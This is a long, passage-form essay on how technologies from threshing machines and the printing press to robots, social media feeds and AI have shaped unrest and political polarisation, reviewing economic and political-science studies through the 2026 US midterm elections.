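| Weak compensation | Nobody makes up the lost income | Employers or the state pay, or retrain people for better work |
| Blame | The losers hold somebody responsible | They put it down to bad luck |
| Political action | They riot, strike or change their vote | They move away or give up on politics |

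The link between machines and lost livelihoods was weaker in Germany than in the United States. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) reviews research which found that each extra industrial robot in an American local labour market cut employment there by about six workers. Robots cut German factory jobs too, but new jobs in other sectors, mostly business services, made up for the loss. Some Germans were still worse off, since wage inequality rose and young people had fewer factory jobs to enter.

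Blame is the hardest step to predict, because people often cannot tell whether they lost their job to a machine or a foreign competitor. In a 2014 survey of jobless Americans of prime working age, cited in *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018), 35 per cent gave technology replacing jobs as a reason and 32 per cent gave jobs going overseas. In an experiment that Anelli and colleagues describe, participants chose to lay off more immigrants when the layoffs were due to automation than when they were due to a general restructuring. Technology can therefore feed disputes over immigration or trade even when nobody mentions machines.

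The people who lose most may take no political action. According to a research summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, the radical right mainly attracts voters who fear decline, while those already in hardship tend to lose interest in politics.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

In August 1830 farm workers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines. Over the next two years more than 3,000 riots, arson attacks and other incidents spread across 45 counties, the largest wave of unrest in English history. People called them the Swing riots, after the fictitious "Captain Swing" who signed threatening letters to farmers. Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of about five.

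Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They located machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and a series of farming surveys, then compared their locations with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of those without.

This comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or some other local condition may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers found harder to grow on heavy clay, so soil affected the use of machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about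 half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and less than half as many riots. The two kinds of parish had seen similar amounts of unrest before 1830, so a long-standing difference between them is unlikely to explain the gap in riots.

The soil method gives an estimate of 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots for each machine, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simpler calculation. The larger figure is too high to take literally, because at 6.5 riots each, the roughly 600 machines in the data would have caused 3,900 riots, and only about 3,000 took place. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement for one, so each recorded machine stands for several others. The study is strong evidence that machines caused riots, but it gives only a rough idea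 of how many each one caused.

A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the outbreak to a wildfire.

Two other patterns in the riots fit the later steps of the explanation. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near a manufacturing town, where labourers could look for other work, as it was in remote parishes. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families had grazed animals. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes.

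The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out 19. The riots may still have held back new technology. A 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, although the published article leaves this finding out.

### The Luddites and slow wage growth

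The Luddite attacks of 1811–13 are harder to blame on new technology. In Nottinghamshire the Luddites smashed knitting frames, which had been invented more than two centuries earlier, because employers were using them to make cheap, shoddy stockings and were cutting rates of pay. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire did attack newer machines that replaced their skilled work. Both groups were also suffering from high food prices and the loss of export markets during the war with Napoleon. The government made frame-breaking punishable by death and sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian peninsula in 1808.

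According to Frey and colleagues, such violence occurred during a long period when ordinary workers gained little from industrialisation. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker grew by 46 per cent but real wages by only 14 per cent. Working hours increased by about 20 per cent over roughly the same period, so real hourly wages probably fell. Meanwhile, the profit share of national income doubled.

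Hand-loom weavers did worst. The power loom drove their earnings down to subsistence level, and the owners of the new textile mills had little need for them. They preferred to hire children, who made up about half of the mills' workforce by the 1830s. In Northamptonshire, where the local cloth trade could not compete with mechanised factories elsewhere, former weavers crowded into farm work that paid much less than weaving once had.

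Economic historians still argue about these wage figures. Gregory Clark's price index, for example, implies faster growth in real wages after the 1820s. Britain was also at war for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and its population was growing quickly. Both could have held wages down even without new machines. Slow wage growth may explain why workers were discontented, but it cannot explain why they rioted in one year rather than another, because wages grew slowly for sixty years while the attacks came in short bursts, often when food was expensive or trade was bad.

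### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Unlike most Luddites and Swing rioters, modern workers can express such a grievance by voting. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examines whether they do so in western Europe.

The researchers could not just compare people in different jobs, because automation may already have kept some people out of jobs they would otherwise have had. A young man without a degree in a car-making region, for example, might now deliver parcels when he would once have worked in the local factory. The researchers therefore estimated which occupations a person of a given age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread. They combined these estimates with measures of how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing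 robots.

Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, reports that someone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone at the 25th. The gap is large relative to average support in the sample, which was about 5 per cent. It remained after the researchers allowed for hostility to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

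The 2019 paper found that automation did not increase support for the left, and may have reduced support for mainstream left-wing parties. This may seem surprising, because left-wing parties promise to compensate people who lose out to automation, and workers in jobs at risk tell pollsters that they want more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest that promises of compensation became less believable after the financial crisis left governments short of money, and that the radical right's general promise of protection appealed more. Stanig also suspects that weaker trade unions are partly responsible, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Unions had long connected factory workers to left-wing parties.

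Comparing people who are more and less exposed to robots does not show how much of the radical right's overall growth is due to robots. Germany had more robots per worker than any other large European country long before its main radical-right party, the AfD, was founded in 2013. The AfD's vote share doubled from 10.4 per cent in 2021 to 20.8 per cent in 2025, according to *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe*. The number of robots grew much more slowly. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* gives automation only a "subsidiary role" in the rise of European extremism.

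The reaction may reach beyond factory workers. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* reports that feeling vulnerable to new technology affects which parties graduates prefer, and links that feeling to support for right-wing populists. The study measures people's own sense of risk, so the link may arise because pessimistic people are more likely both to feel threatened and to vote for such parties.

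### Robots, Chinese imports and American elections

Frey and colleagues studied the 2016 American presidential election, in which Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton. For each local labour market, they multiplied each industry's share of workers by its growth in robots per worker from 2011 to 2015, then added the results. An area that depended on car plants would score higher than one that depended on hospitals.

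Between 2012 and 2016, the Republican vote share rose by 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots than in one at the 25th. Allowing for population, industry, trade and differences between states shrank the gap to about 0.4 points. The gap rose to about 0.9 points when exposure was based on where industries were in 1980, which reduces the influence of recent local troubles. A further check, using the spread of robots in Europe, was too imprecise to be informative once it included all these factors.

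They also calculated that if exposure had grown by 95 per cent less, Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, though her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01 points. Trump's combined lead in the three states was only 77,744 votes, so anything that moved one voter in a hundred could have decided the election. Researchers who study Chinese imports likewise calculated that an import surge half as large would have given Clinton the three states.

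That second calculation comes from Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization*. China's share of world manufacturing exports grew from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010, and American factories that made competing goods closed or shed workers. The researchers measured each area's exposure in much the same way as in the robot study, and isolated the part of the import growth that came from changes in China rather than from American demand. They then compared areas at the 75th and 25th percentiles:

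| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed areas |
|---|---|
| Campaign donations from left-wing donors, 2002–10 | Rose 35 per cent more |
| Campaign donations from right-wing donors, 2002–10 | Rose 23 per cent more |
| Campaign donations from moderate donors, 2002–10 | No clear difference |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican to Congress, 2002–16 | Rose 13 percentage points more |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–08 | Rose 0.9 percentage points more |

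Moderate Democrats lost the most seats. Conservative Republicans replaced them in mostly white areas, and liberal Democrats in areas where white people were a minority. Several of the estimates are only just statistically significant, and Autor and colleagues describe their evidence as "strong though not definitive". Still, the pattern of donations is ideological polarisation in the strict sense, because both ends gained relative to the middle, whereas a swing towards Trump or a European radical-right party moves voters in only one direction. None of these studies measured how much supporters of opposing parties dislike each other.

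Trade may divide a country more than technology does, because its damage is easier to see. Chinese imports hit towns that specialised in labour-intensive manufacturing, while computers also changed office work in rich cities. Like the import surge, the threshing machine hit whole communities, taking away the main winter job in many villages. Governments should find it easier to compensate people who lose out to automation than people who lose out to imports, because factories that close leave nothing to tax. Colantone points out in Bocconi University's account that firms that buy robots tend to be successful, so governments can tax them to pay for that help.

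Neither robots nor Chinese imports can have started American polarisation. The two parties in Congress have been moving apart since the late 1970s, when industrial robots were rare and China had barely begun to trade with the West.

### Why American parties were close in the mid-twentieth century

Transformative technologies do not reliably divide societies. American politics did not become more polarised between 1920 and 1970, even though several such technologies spread widely in that period. About a third of homes had electricity in 1920, and more than nine in ten did by 1950. Cars became common, and television reached most households within a decade. Machines also displaced workers on a scale few modern technologies have matched. Farm employment fell from more than 13 million in 1910 to under 5 million in 1970, largely because of tractors and harvesters.

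Yet the parties in Congress grew closer. In *Polarized America*, the political scientists Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal used recorded votes to place members of Congress on a left–right scale, where members who usually voted together sat close together. They measured polarisation as the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican. It was large around 1900, shrank in the following decades and stayed small until the 1970s. Income inequality followed a similar path. By the usual estimates, the richest 1 per cent received about a fifth of all income in the late 1920s and about a tenth in the 1970s, and their share has since risen again.

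Frey and colleagues note that telephone operators, railway telegraphers and dockworkers all lost jobs to machines in this period, but most people who had to change jobs moved into better-paid ones, because manufacturing was expanding and Americans were staying longer at school. Institutions helped too. Laws passed in 1935 created unemployment insurance and protected the right to join a union. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the Pacific coast agreed to accept new machinery in return for $29 million from employers, paid over five and a half years towards early retirement and guaranteed earnings. National broadcasting, which gave Americans much of the same news, may also have helped to limit political conflict.

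But the parties were close partly because the Democrats included both northern liberals and southern segregationists, which had little to do with work or wages. Many of the southerners voted with the Republicans on economic questions. Southern states prevented most Black citizens from voting, which protected these politicians from challenge. After the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, white southern conservatives gradually moved to the Republican Party. That shift would probably have widened the gap in Congress even if incomes had stayed as equal as before.

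Although the parties in Congress were close together politically, about 4.6 million American workers went on strike in 1946, more than in any earlier year, mostly over pay that had fallen behind prices. The mid-century record therefore counts against the claim that new technology always drives parties apart, but it is weaker evidence on whether technology causes unrest.

The link between inequality and polarisation is also uncertain. Each fell once and rose once in a century, so the two curves can match by chance or because something else moved both. Polarisation may also increase inequality. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal argue that it makes laws that would reduce inequality harder to pass. The federal minimum wage, for example, does not rise automatically with prices, so it loses value whenever Congress cannot agree to raise it. If they are right, an economic shock that pushes the parties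 apart also makes it harder for Congress to compensate the people hurt by the shock.

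## Printing, broadcasting, the internet and polarisation

Technology can also divide a society without putting anyone out of work, by changing who can reach whom and with what message. A new medium may help critics of a church or government find an audience, or let people choose news that suits their side. It may also give a whole country the same evening news. Researchers have measured outcomes ranging from a city's religion to voters' dislike of the other party, and only some of these are polarisation in the strict sense.

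### Printing and the Reformation

In 1517 Martin Luther attacked the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences, which promised buyers less punishment for their sins. German printers soon found that his short pamphlets sold well. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, found that cities with a printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600 than cities without one.

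Printers preferred prosperous towns with many readers, and such towns might have turned Protestant anyway. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg developed his press, to estimate the effect of printing. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get printers earlier. The method works only if distance affected religion in no other way, which is hard to guarantee because rulers and trade routes also differed between regions.

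Competition between printers also mattered. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold used data on what European cities printed between 1454 and 1600 to show that competition predicted what kinds of books printers produced, and that cities that printed more Protestant works also changed their institutions more. Competition might have been strongest in cities that were already restless, so they also studied what happened after printers died, since these deaths changed local markets at times nobody had chosen. They found the same relationships. According to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), this competition may have done as much as the press itself to start the changes that followed.

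Printing did not create the quarrel between Luther and the Church. Printers had been at work for more than sixty years before his protest, and Gutenberg himself printed indulgences for the Church in the 1450s. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Axios that the technology was "an accelerant". Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that books were crucial to Luther's early success in Germany but doubt that the same was true elsewhere. Paris and Venice were among the largest printing centres in Europe, and both stayed Catholic.

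Rubin's result also concerns conversion rather than conflict. A city that converted as a whole could remain fairly united. In France, where Protestants were a minority, Catholics and Protestants fought eight civil wars between 1562 and 1598.

### Cable news and mobile internet

Conservatives choose to watch conservative news, so a survey showing that Fox News viewers vote Republican is weak evidence that the channel influences their votes. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) addressed this problem by using channel numbers. Americans watch a cable channel more when it has a low number, and the numbers were unrelated to the local characteristics that predict how people vote. Among viewers who watched 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week because of its channel number, the Republican vote share was 0.3 percentage points higher.

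Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which voters choose news they agree with and the news moves them further in the same direction. In an interview with the American Economic Association, which published the study, Yurukoglu said that removing one channel could shift vote shares by up to six or seven points in later years. That estimate is a large extrapolation from a few minutes of viewing. He also described the rise in polarisation among the public as fairly modest and much smaller than the rise in Congress, where the parties had been moving apart for almost twenty years before Fox News went on air in 1996.

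The best cross-country evidence concerns 3G, the mobile networks that made it practical to use the internet on a phone. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. As coverage spread through a region, approval of the government fell, but only where the government did not censor the internet. The fall was larger where such a government did censor newspapers and television.

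Some of the lost approval was deserved. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about secret offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their governments as corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G raised approval instead. But in European elections, Guriev and colleagues found that governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Better information cannot easily explain this pattern. Voters may have blamed the whole political establishment, or populists may have been better at using the new medium. The study measured distrust of governments, which can rise without citizens disliking each other more.

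### Radio, television and cheaper newspapers

German radio had opposite political effects within a few weeks, depending on who ran it. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places that could receive radio with similar places that could not. Between 1930 and early 1933, when political news on air was hostile to the Nazis, access to radio reduced their share of the vote. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his government took over the stations. By the election of 5 March, the earlier effect had disappeared.

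Nazi radio later encouraged people to join the party, attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. It worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired where anti-Semitism had been weak. Because listeners react according to what they already believe, a single national message can widen the differences between regions.

Television at first reduced political polarisation in the United States. *Media and polarization* (Campante and Hojman, 2013) studied its arrival in the 1940s and 1950s, when it reached some places years before others, and found that broadcast television made members of the House of Representatives less extreme. Radio in the 1920s and 1930s was also associated with lower polarisation, although the evidence that radio was the cause is weaker.

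In an earlier, 2010 version of the paper, Campante and Hojman proposed two reasons. Television gave people with different views much the same news, so their opinions converged. It also made politics easier to follow, which could bring more casual and moderate voters to the polls. The first reason appeared to matter more.

Television may also have contributed to the polarisation of later decades, even while it made the representatives of the 1950s more moderate. Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson found in *Media Competition and News Diets* that television took readers and advertisers from local newspapers, which then printed less local news. Votes for Congress came to match votes for president more closely. A representative whose voters judge them mainly by national party has less reason to work with the other side.

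Newspapers had become less partisan much earlier. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) reports that 11 per cent of American urban daily papers were independent of a political party in 1870 and 62 per cent in 1920. Politicians had funded many of the earlier papers, directly or through government printing contracts. Cheaper paper and faster presses then made it profitable to sell to a mass audience.

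Suppose a party paid a newspaper $10,000 a year for its support, and the paper lost 5,000 readers by supporting the party. If each reader brought in $1 of profit a year, the owner would take the party's money. If cheaper printing raised the profit to $3 a reader, the lost readers would cost the paper $15,000 a year, and the owner would make more money by becoming independent.

Newspapers became less partisan, but this did not quickly make politics less partisan. The parties in Congress were still far apart around 1900, when the change in the press was well under way.

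### Whether the internet explains American polarisation

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *The Internet, Political Polarization, and the 2016 Election*, found that over about twenty years their index of polarisation rose twice as much among Americans aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39. The older group was much less likely to use social media or get political news online. This is evidence against the internet being the main cause of polarisation in the United States, since polarisation should then have grown most among the people who used the internet most.

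The comparison does not rule out the internet as a cause of polarisation. In their summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the three economists acknowledge that young people might have passed their polarisation on to older people. Politicians and television producers could also have taken more extreme positions to please an online audience, and older people would have heard them without going online. The economists think the internet could be the main cause only if these indirect effects were very large compared with the direct one. Cable news is a simpler explanation for the age pattern, since its audience is mostly old.

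Other rich countries adopted the internet at about the same time as the United States, but polarisation did not follow the same course in all of them. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* used four decades of surveys from twelve countries to measure how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards others. The gap grew fastest in the United States, grew more slowly in five other countries and shrank in the remaining six.

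NBER's *Affective Polarization in the Wealthy, Democratic World* summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered nine countries. The gap widened by almost 70 per cent in the United States between 1978 and 2016 and narrowed by more than 35 per cent in Germany over nearly the same period. Internet use rose faster in the countries where polarisation fell. The internet therefore does not polarise every society that adopts it, though nine or twelve countries are too few to rule out an effect that depends on local conditions, such as having only two large parties.

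### Experiments with social media feeds

Researchers can test the algorithms that choose which posts social media users see by changing them for some users and not others. Academics did this with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. Posts from sources that shared the user's politics made up 36 per cent of the feed in the treated group and 54 per cent in the control group. Politically neutral sources filled most of the gap.

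The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party. Two further experiments had similar results. One, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), showed people the newest posts first. They spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political content, but their attitudes did not detectably change. The other experiment removed reshared posts. In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center podcast interview with Andy Guess, one of the researchers, the host concludes that the algorithm may not be to blame.

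Seeing posts from your own side may affect polarisation less than seeing hostile ones. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of hostile posts on 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model marked political posts that expressed several hostile or anti-democratic attitudes, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds.

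On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with the average rise in American polarisation over about three years. The estimates are uncertain, with a range of about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming effect, and the effects may have faded after the final survey, which came the day after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

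*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. For up to six months around the 2024 election, the researchers gave 9,386 people either the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives. Some favoured posts that both parties' supporters might like, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they became cooler towards their own side. Support for political violence did not change.

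These findings are compatible with the Meta results. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they could easily have missed one of 0.027. The gap in warmth has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, or roughly 24 degrees, and 1.5 degrees is about a sixteenth of that. The true effect of better feeds could be larger, because the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. But these experiments provide no evidence that feeds account for most of the rise.

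Turning an algorithm off may also not reveal the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to spend seven weeks in 2023 on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations; the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, for instance, rose from 33 to 41 per cent. Turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it did not change their opinions.

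The likely reason is that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they began to follow. Someone who later switches to a chronological feed still sees those accounts, so an experiment that only turns the algorithm off would miss its earlier influence. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

The algorithm did not affect how much people disliked the other party. But the change in opinions seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats. If so, the algorithm increased ideological polarisation but not affective polarisation. However, Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to be sure of the difference between the parties.

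### Control, competition and sources of income

The same medium can divide people or bring them together, and three features of the media market help to explain which it does:

| Medium | Who chose the content | Number of outlets | Main income | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German printing, 1500s | Private printers | Many | Sales | Helped a new faith to spread |
| American newspapers, 1870–1920 | Private owners | Many | Sales and advertising, in place of party money | Papers became less partisan |
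| German radio before 1933 | Elected governments | One national system | Licence fees | Cost the Nazis votes |
| German radio under the Nazis | The Nazi government | One national system | Licence fees | Incited hatred where anti-Semitism was already strong |
| American television, 1940s–50s | Private networks | A few | Advertising | Made representatives less extreme |
| American cable news | Private companies | Many | Subscriptions and advertising | Moved viewers towards the channel's politics |
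| X in 2023 | The owner's algorithm | Millions of accounts | Mostly advertising | Moved some users to the right |

The number of outlets does not by itself determine how partisan they are. Competition encouraged printers to sell Protestant pamphlets, but it encouraged American newspapers to drop their party ties. The difference may lie in how large an audience an outlet needs. A newspaper that had to reach 40 per cent of a city's households to pay for its presses would have lost money by offending half of them. A cable channel can prosper with 2 per cent of households, so it can appeal to only one side. The internet has lowered the necessary audience further, and a single activist can now make a living from a few thousand subscribers.

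Relying on a few outlets makes their owners very powerful. The Nazis could turn German radio from an obstacle into a tool because they had only one system to seize. Guriev and colleagues' results suggest that calm may also be a sign of censorship. X carries many voices, but a single owner controls which of them people hear. A company that runs a popular chatbot has similar power over the chatbot's answers.

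Critics often blame social media's business model for polarisation, because companies earn more the longer people scroll. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and that posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and increased it on X by about 19 seconds.

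All these experiments changed what some people read but left writers' incentives the same. If a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, politicians and journalists who wanted attention would have to adapt to it. Stray and colleagues expect this adaptation to make a friendlier algorithm more effective, but only a platform's owner could test that.

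## AI in domestic politics

AI could divide a society by taking away people's work, as threshing machines did, or by changing what people read and believe, as printing did. People can also argue over AI itself before many of them have lost anything because of it, and in the United States this dispute has so far grown faster than the losses AI has caused.

### Jobs lost and jobs feared

American unemployment was 3.6 per cent in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Hiring had stalled, but there was no sign of mass unemployment.

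Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide usually lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people a month. The count could be too high if some companies attribute cuts to AI that they made because of a bad year, or too low because it leaves out companies that stop hiring junior staff instead of laying people off.

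Young people looking for a first job do seem to have suffered. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from a large American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. In Denmark, however, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1 per cent. The surveys ended in 2024, when AI was much less capable, so the result is weak evidence about 2026.

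American workers as a group are also getting a smaller share of what the economy produces. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, which is all income earned in the country, in the third quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) noted that 2026 could be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. AI may have contributed by raising technology companies' profits, but the share has been falling since about 2000, so AI cannot have caused most of the decline.

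Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. This is more than the number of layoffs that companies blame on AI, but the new jobs are going to different people from those who lost theirs. A graphic designer laid off in Chicago, for example, is unlikely to become an electrician in rural Texas.

Fear of losing work to AI has spread much further than job losses themselves. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Andrew Mamo, a Democratic campaign adviser, heard young union members in Michigan worry about taking on debt to learn skills that AI might make useless. Many people expect the harm to fall on others. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center report in which 62 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers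 over the next twenty years, but only 28 per cent expected a major impact on themselves.

Fear alone can change votes, since the radical right in Europe mainly attracts people who expect their position to decline. But AI may not push people in the same political direction as robots did, because robots threatened factory workers, often men without degrees, while AI threatens programmers, designers and accountants. Research on automation and politics still mostly concerns factories. In their introduction to a volume on the political economy of AI, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues describe a study by Petrova and colleagues, which found that factory automation probably made right-wing populist politicians more active in the affected areas. Voters' anger may therefore depend partly on which politicians take up the issue.

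### Views on AI by party

Americans of both parties are uneasy about AI. In 2021 and 2025, the Pew Research Center asked whether people were more concerned than excited about its use in daily life. Two polls in September 2026 asked about its risks and how fast it is developing. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports the first. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the second, an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults.

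| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2021) | 31% | 45% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2025) | 51% | 50% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, 2026) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow, 2026) | 76% | 54% |

The questions differ, so the table does not show a single trend, but Republicans were the more worried party in 2021 and Democrats in 2026. One likely reason for the change is that Donald Trump has promoted AI since he returned to office in January 2025, and many voters follow their party's leaders on unfamiliar subjects. In TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* (September 2026), he warns that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor".

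Majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast, and the 22-point gap between them is small by American standards. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans called climate change a major threat, a gap of 55 points. Labow found that similar shares of each party wanted the government to protect workers, keep AI under human control and promote innovation. They disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries, which are older partisan disputes that now extend to AI.

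Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, while Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) gave Democrats one. Opinions of AI itself are also unsettled. In Navigator's polls, its net favourability moved from minus 9 points in September to plus 1 in October.

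In Canada, the far left and the far right were both more sceptical of AI, and traditional conservatives were its strongest supporters, according to research by Mansell and colleagues that Agrawal and colleagues summarise. A disagreement like this could divide parties internally without moving them further apart.

The American polls show some ideological polarisation over AI. The pollsters did not ask whether AI makes people dislike supporters of the other party more, so the results are not evidence of affective polarisation.

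### The midterm elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

Voters were most united over data centres. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, as voters approved 27 measures against them and rejected 13 that favoured them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. These places were not typical, since the question usually reached the ballot because residents had already organised. But a national Gallup survey in May had found that seven in ten Americans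 opposed an AI data centre in their community.

Politicians are more divided by party than these voters are. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress from 1, for AI sceptics, to 5, for AI "boosters". The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

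Data centres may attract anger because people can see them. In focus groups, voters described them as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Threshing machines were also visible targets, but the labourers who attacked them had already lost winter wages to them. Many opponents of data centres object to noise, water use or higher bills, and they might oppose a large factory for the same reasons. Votes against data centres therefore only partly reflect opposition to AI.

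AI seems to have decided few votes for Congress. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that 1 per cent of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) likewise concludes that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), however, says that anger over data centres helped fuel Democratic victories. These two judgements are partly compatible, because someone who names the cost of living as their main concern may be thinking of an electricity bill. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) makes this point, connecting AI to voters' worries about the economy and corruption.

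Individual candidates' results are weaker evidence than they may appear. Newsweek noted that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had "booster" records, but that is about what we would expect by chance if about 85 per cent of all House Republicans had such records. In South Carolina the Republican senator Darlene Graham, who had received $4.5 million from AI interests, lost to a Democrat whose advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". Democrats also won Senate races that month in Kansas and Texas, so a national swing might have defeated her anyway.

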